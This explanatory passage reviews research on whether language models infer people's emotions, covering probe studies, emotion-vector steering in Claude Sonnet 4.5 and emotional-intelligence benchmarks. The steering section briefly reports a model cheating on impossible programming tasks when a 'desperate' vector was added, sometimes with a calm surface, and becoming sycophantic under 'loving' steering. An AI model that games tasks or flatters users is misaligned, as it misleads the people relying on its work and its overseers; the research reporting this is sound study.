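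Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people to submit their own social media posts and choose, from a list of 27 emotions and "neutral", everything that each post expressed. Other people and five language models then labelled the same 729 posts. Some of the human readers shared the author's age group, gender and race, while others differed in at least two of these. The scores below are averages across the emotions, out of 1:

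| Who read the posts | Precision: how often an emotion they named was one the author had chosen | Recall: how many of the author's emotions they found | F1, which combines the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models did better because they missed fewer emotions. When they named one, they were right about as often as people similar to the author. Those people matched or beat the models on sadness and grief, which matter a lot in emotional support.

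These were public posts up to a year old, so some of the people who wrote them may have misremembered what they felt. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but a language model also did better than human readers in a newer comparison. In *CAREBench* (2026), Claude averaged an F1 of 0.513 across ten negative emotions, against 0.449 for human readers. Shame is probably the closest of the ten to the embarrassment of failing a test in front of a parent. Claude and the human readers each found just under a third of the cases of shame, but Claude was right 64% of the times it named shame, compared with 32% for the human readers.

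Some comparisons are less favourable to the models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), small models matched people's self-reported emotions about 40% of the time or slightly more, while human readers did so about 50% of the time. In *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), most models failed to match what people had reported, and GPT-4o did about as well as some much smaller and older kinds of model.

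Leading models can guess feelings from text about as well as strangers can, and sometimes better, but strangers aren't very good at it. The text often doesn't contain enough information. Asking may be a better way for a chatbot to find out that a user is embarrassed than making a more sophisticated guess.

### Reading an emotion from a model's internal activity

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can test whether these numbers contain information about an emotion by training a linear probe, which is a very simple classifier. For each emotion, the probe multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the results:

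score for an emotion = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + ... + b

The h values are the activations, the w values are weights learned from labelled examples, and b is a constant. The probe predicts the emotion with the highest score. Because a probe can do little on its own, its success suggests that the activations already contained the information in an accessible form.

In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) applied this method to Llama-3.2-3B, a small model Meta released in 2024. They gave it 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions, and averaged its activations over each description. On descriptions held back for testing, the best probe identified the emotion 63.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

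A more useful comparison is with a classifier that saw only which words the description contained, which scored 54.6%. Much of the probe's success could therefore come from telltale words such as "scared". The probe scored nine points higher, which suggests that the model also encodes something about how the words fit together. But the probe did no better than the word-based classifier at telling "afraid" from "terrified", scoring about 60% where guessing would give 50%. Both did better at telling "sad" from "devastated", with the probe at 75.5% and the word-based classifier at 66.7%.

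Bollepally and colleagues then measured the model's attention as it wrote replies, meaning the weight it gave each earlier token when generating a new one. Emotional words in the user's message received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the other words. But the model's instructions were to rate how emotional the situation was as well as to reply, so the rating task may have contributed to the extra attention.

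Finally, they measured how closely the message and the reply matched the emotion. To get a direction representing anger, for example, they subtracted the average activations for all ten emotions from the average for anger. They then measured each text's cosine similarity to the emotion's direction, where 1 means pointing the same way and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity fell from 0.239 for users' messages to 0.125 for the replies. The fall was largest for "furious" (0.269) and "angry" (0.229), while the similarity rose slightly for "grateful".

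This fall does not show a loss of empathy, because a good reply to anger need not resemble anger. If someone is furious about a dent in their car, a calm reply that takes the fury seriously would score low, and so might one that ignores it.

Some of the messages also don't express the emotion in their label. For example, "I spent 5 hours baking a cake yesterday" opens a conversation labelled "furious", presumably because something happened to the cake later. A cheerful reply about baking would be reasonable, but it would count as a move away from fury.

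The study used one small model, one prompt and 20 replies per emotion. It also didn't test causation. A probe can find information that the model never uses, and attention to a word doesn't show that the word affected the reply. Bollepally and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend experiments that alter the activations.

### Changing the emotion inside a model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic did this with a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, conveying the emotion without naming it. Like Bollepally and colleagues, they averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the overall average to get an "emotion vector". They also removed patterns that appeared in neutral text.

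They then checked whether the vectors respond to meaning rather than to individual words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol for pain and asks for help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams increased the activity of the "terrified" vector. The user's stated feeling was the same in both versions, so the vector was tracking the danger, which a chatbot should recognize even when the user is in a good mood.

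In another test, a user said their ten-year marriage had lately been either "really hard" or "really good", then described plans for an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. Just before the model replied, its "happy" vector was more active in the good version, so its internal activity already depended on the user's situation.

#### Whose emotion it is

A vector might represent the user's emotion or the tone of the coming reply. To separate these possibilities, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages for which the two should differ, such as a complaint that the last answer was useless. The vectors' activity at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation (0.11) with their activity just before the reply. That later activity strongly predicted the reply's emotional tone (0.87).

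The "loving" vector became more active before the reply in all eight cases, including one where the user was bored by a sales report. This looks like an internal version of scripted empathy. But other vectors changed with the message, so the reply may combine standard warmth with something more specific to the message.

#### Steering

To test cause and effect, the researchers steered the model by adding an emotion vector to its activations or subtracting one. Adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting any of these made it harsher.

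In one example, a user believes that their paintings predict disasters and is now scared to paint. Without steering, the model explained why coincidences can seem meaningful and suggested a test, while also taking the fear seriously. Adding more of the "loving" vector made it tell the user that the paintings were a gift, and reducing the vector made it reject the user's belief more bluntly. The more affectionate reply was worse for this person, which fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that training models to be warmer can make them more sycophantic.

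Steering also showed that a model's calm tone, like a person's, can be misleading about its internal state. Adding the "desperate" vector made the model much more likely to cheat on programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. In one transcript, it cheated without any visible expression of desperation.

These experiments are strong evidence that emotion representations affect what a model does. They are less direct evidence that the model tracks the user's feelings, because the vectors mainly represent the emotion of whoever is speaking at that point. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model has a separate set of representations for the other speaker's emotions, with directions almost unrelated to those of the first set. When the model is replying, this second set should represent the user's emotions.

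A direct experiment would keep the driving-test message the same but change the model's representation of the user from embarrassed to relieved. If the model uses this representation, its condolences should disappear. The opposite experiment would change the message but hold the representation fixed, to see whether the reply still adapts to the message. Sofroniew and colleagues cite similar work on other facts about users by Chen and colleagues, who found that models represent a user's age, gender and social class, and that altering these representations changes the model's behaviour.

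### When reading a feeling doesn't lead to a good reply

A model may recognise a feeling and still respond badly. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from 2025 on 480 items in English and Chinese. The tests of perception and cognition used questions with correct answers, such as which emotion a character feels or how serious a crisis is. For interaction, evaluators compared the models' replies in pairs, and the results gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess.

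| Model | Correct answers, English | Interaction rating, English | Correct answers, Chinese | Interaction rating, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53.8% | 949 | 63.0% | 825 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.4% | 1,041 | 64.3% | 1,088 |
| Kimi K2 | 46.9% | 1,263 | 51.8% | 1,214 |

GPT-5 did much better than Kimi K2 on the questions, but evaluators nearly always preferred Kimi K2's replies. In English, GPT-5 won 1.4% of the direct comparisons between the two, excluding draws.

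In one Chinese example, a woman made a candlelit dinner for her anniversary. Her husband came home late without a gift, though he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. The model Doubao pointed out that contrast and described how it might have hurt. GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings, then listed solutions. Replies with stock phrases such as "I understand how you feel" also tended to get lower ratings.

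Lv and colleagues conclude that emotional intelligence in these models is "fragmented". The contrast between GPT-5 and Kimi supports this, but the overall pattern is less certain. Across all nine models, the published averages for correct answers and interaction correlate at about −0.1 in English and −0.2 in Chinese, but with so few models, the true correlation could be around 0.5. GPT-5 was also weak only in some respects. In English, it had the lowest rating for sounding natural but the second-highest for helping people regulate their emotions.

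All nine models did worse on hidden emotions than on obvious ones, and none scored above 38.3% on the hidden ones in English. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, and the colleague asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models chose "grievance", but the correct answer was "aversion/dissatisfaction". A reasonable person might disagree with that answer, and it can't be checked against the colleague's real feelings because the colleague is fictional. The score therefore measures agreement with the experts who wrote the test.

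*AttuneBench* (2026) has a better design for this purpose. Each participant chats with a model and labels every turn. Other models then try to infer the participant's feelings and preferred replies, so the same person provides the standard for both skills.

The gap between recognizing a feeling and responding to it also limits what probes can show. If GPT-5 can name a feeling in a test and then offer a list of solutions, finding that feeling in its activations wouldn't mean that its reply will address the feeling.

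### What evidence of feeling would require

None of these experiments shows that a model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues say that theirs don't. They use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that resembles that of a person feeling an emotion and depends on internal representations of that emotion. The same representations are active when the model reads or writes about a fictional character. An active "sad" vector could therefore mean that the model is processing sadness in a story, which it could do without feeling sad.

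Another difference from human emotion is duration. A person who gets terrible news usually stays sad for a while, even when reading something cheerful. Sofroniew and colleagues' vectors mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words, and a search for a lasting emotional state found nothing convincing. They point out that a model can look back at earlier text, so it may not need a lasting state to behave consistently.

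A model's statements about itself, whether "I feel sad for you" or "I have no feelings," are not good evidence of whether anything behind its words tracks the user's feelings. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) gave language models standard psychological tests and found that they scored lower than people on affective empathy, despite their strengths in cognitive empathy. But *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that such tests were designed for humans and only superficially adapted. A person asked whether other people's sadness affects them can answer from experience, while a model may answer from what it has read about people or from how its developers trained it to describe itself.

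Better evidence would require a theory of which physical or computational processes produce experiences, supported by research on humans and animals. Researchers could then look for those processes in a model. Current theories disagree. If emotions depend on bodily states such as a racing heart, current language models don't have them, even if they contain emotion vectors. If the right pattern of information processing is enough, models might have emotions, and the work on emotion vectors might be relevant.

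How much this matters depends on what the chatbot is for. It can answer a worried patient's question about a rash, and do so kindly, without feeling anything. But a company that tells patients its chatbot cares about them makes a claim nobody can currently support.
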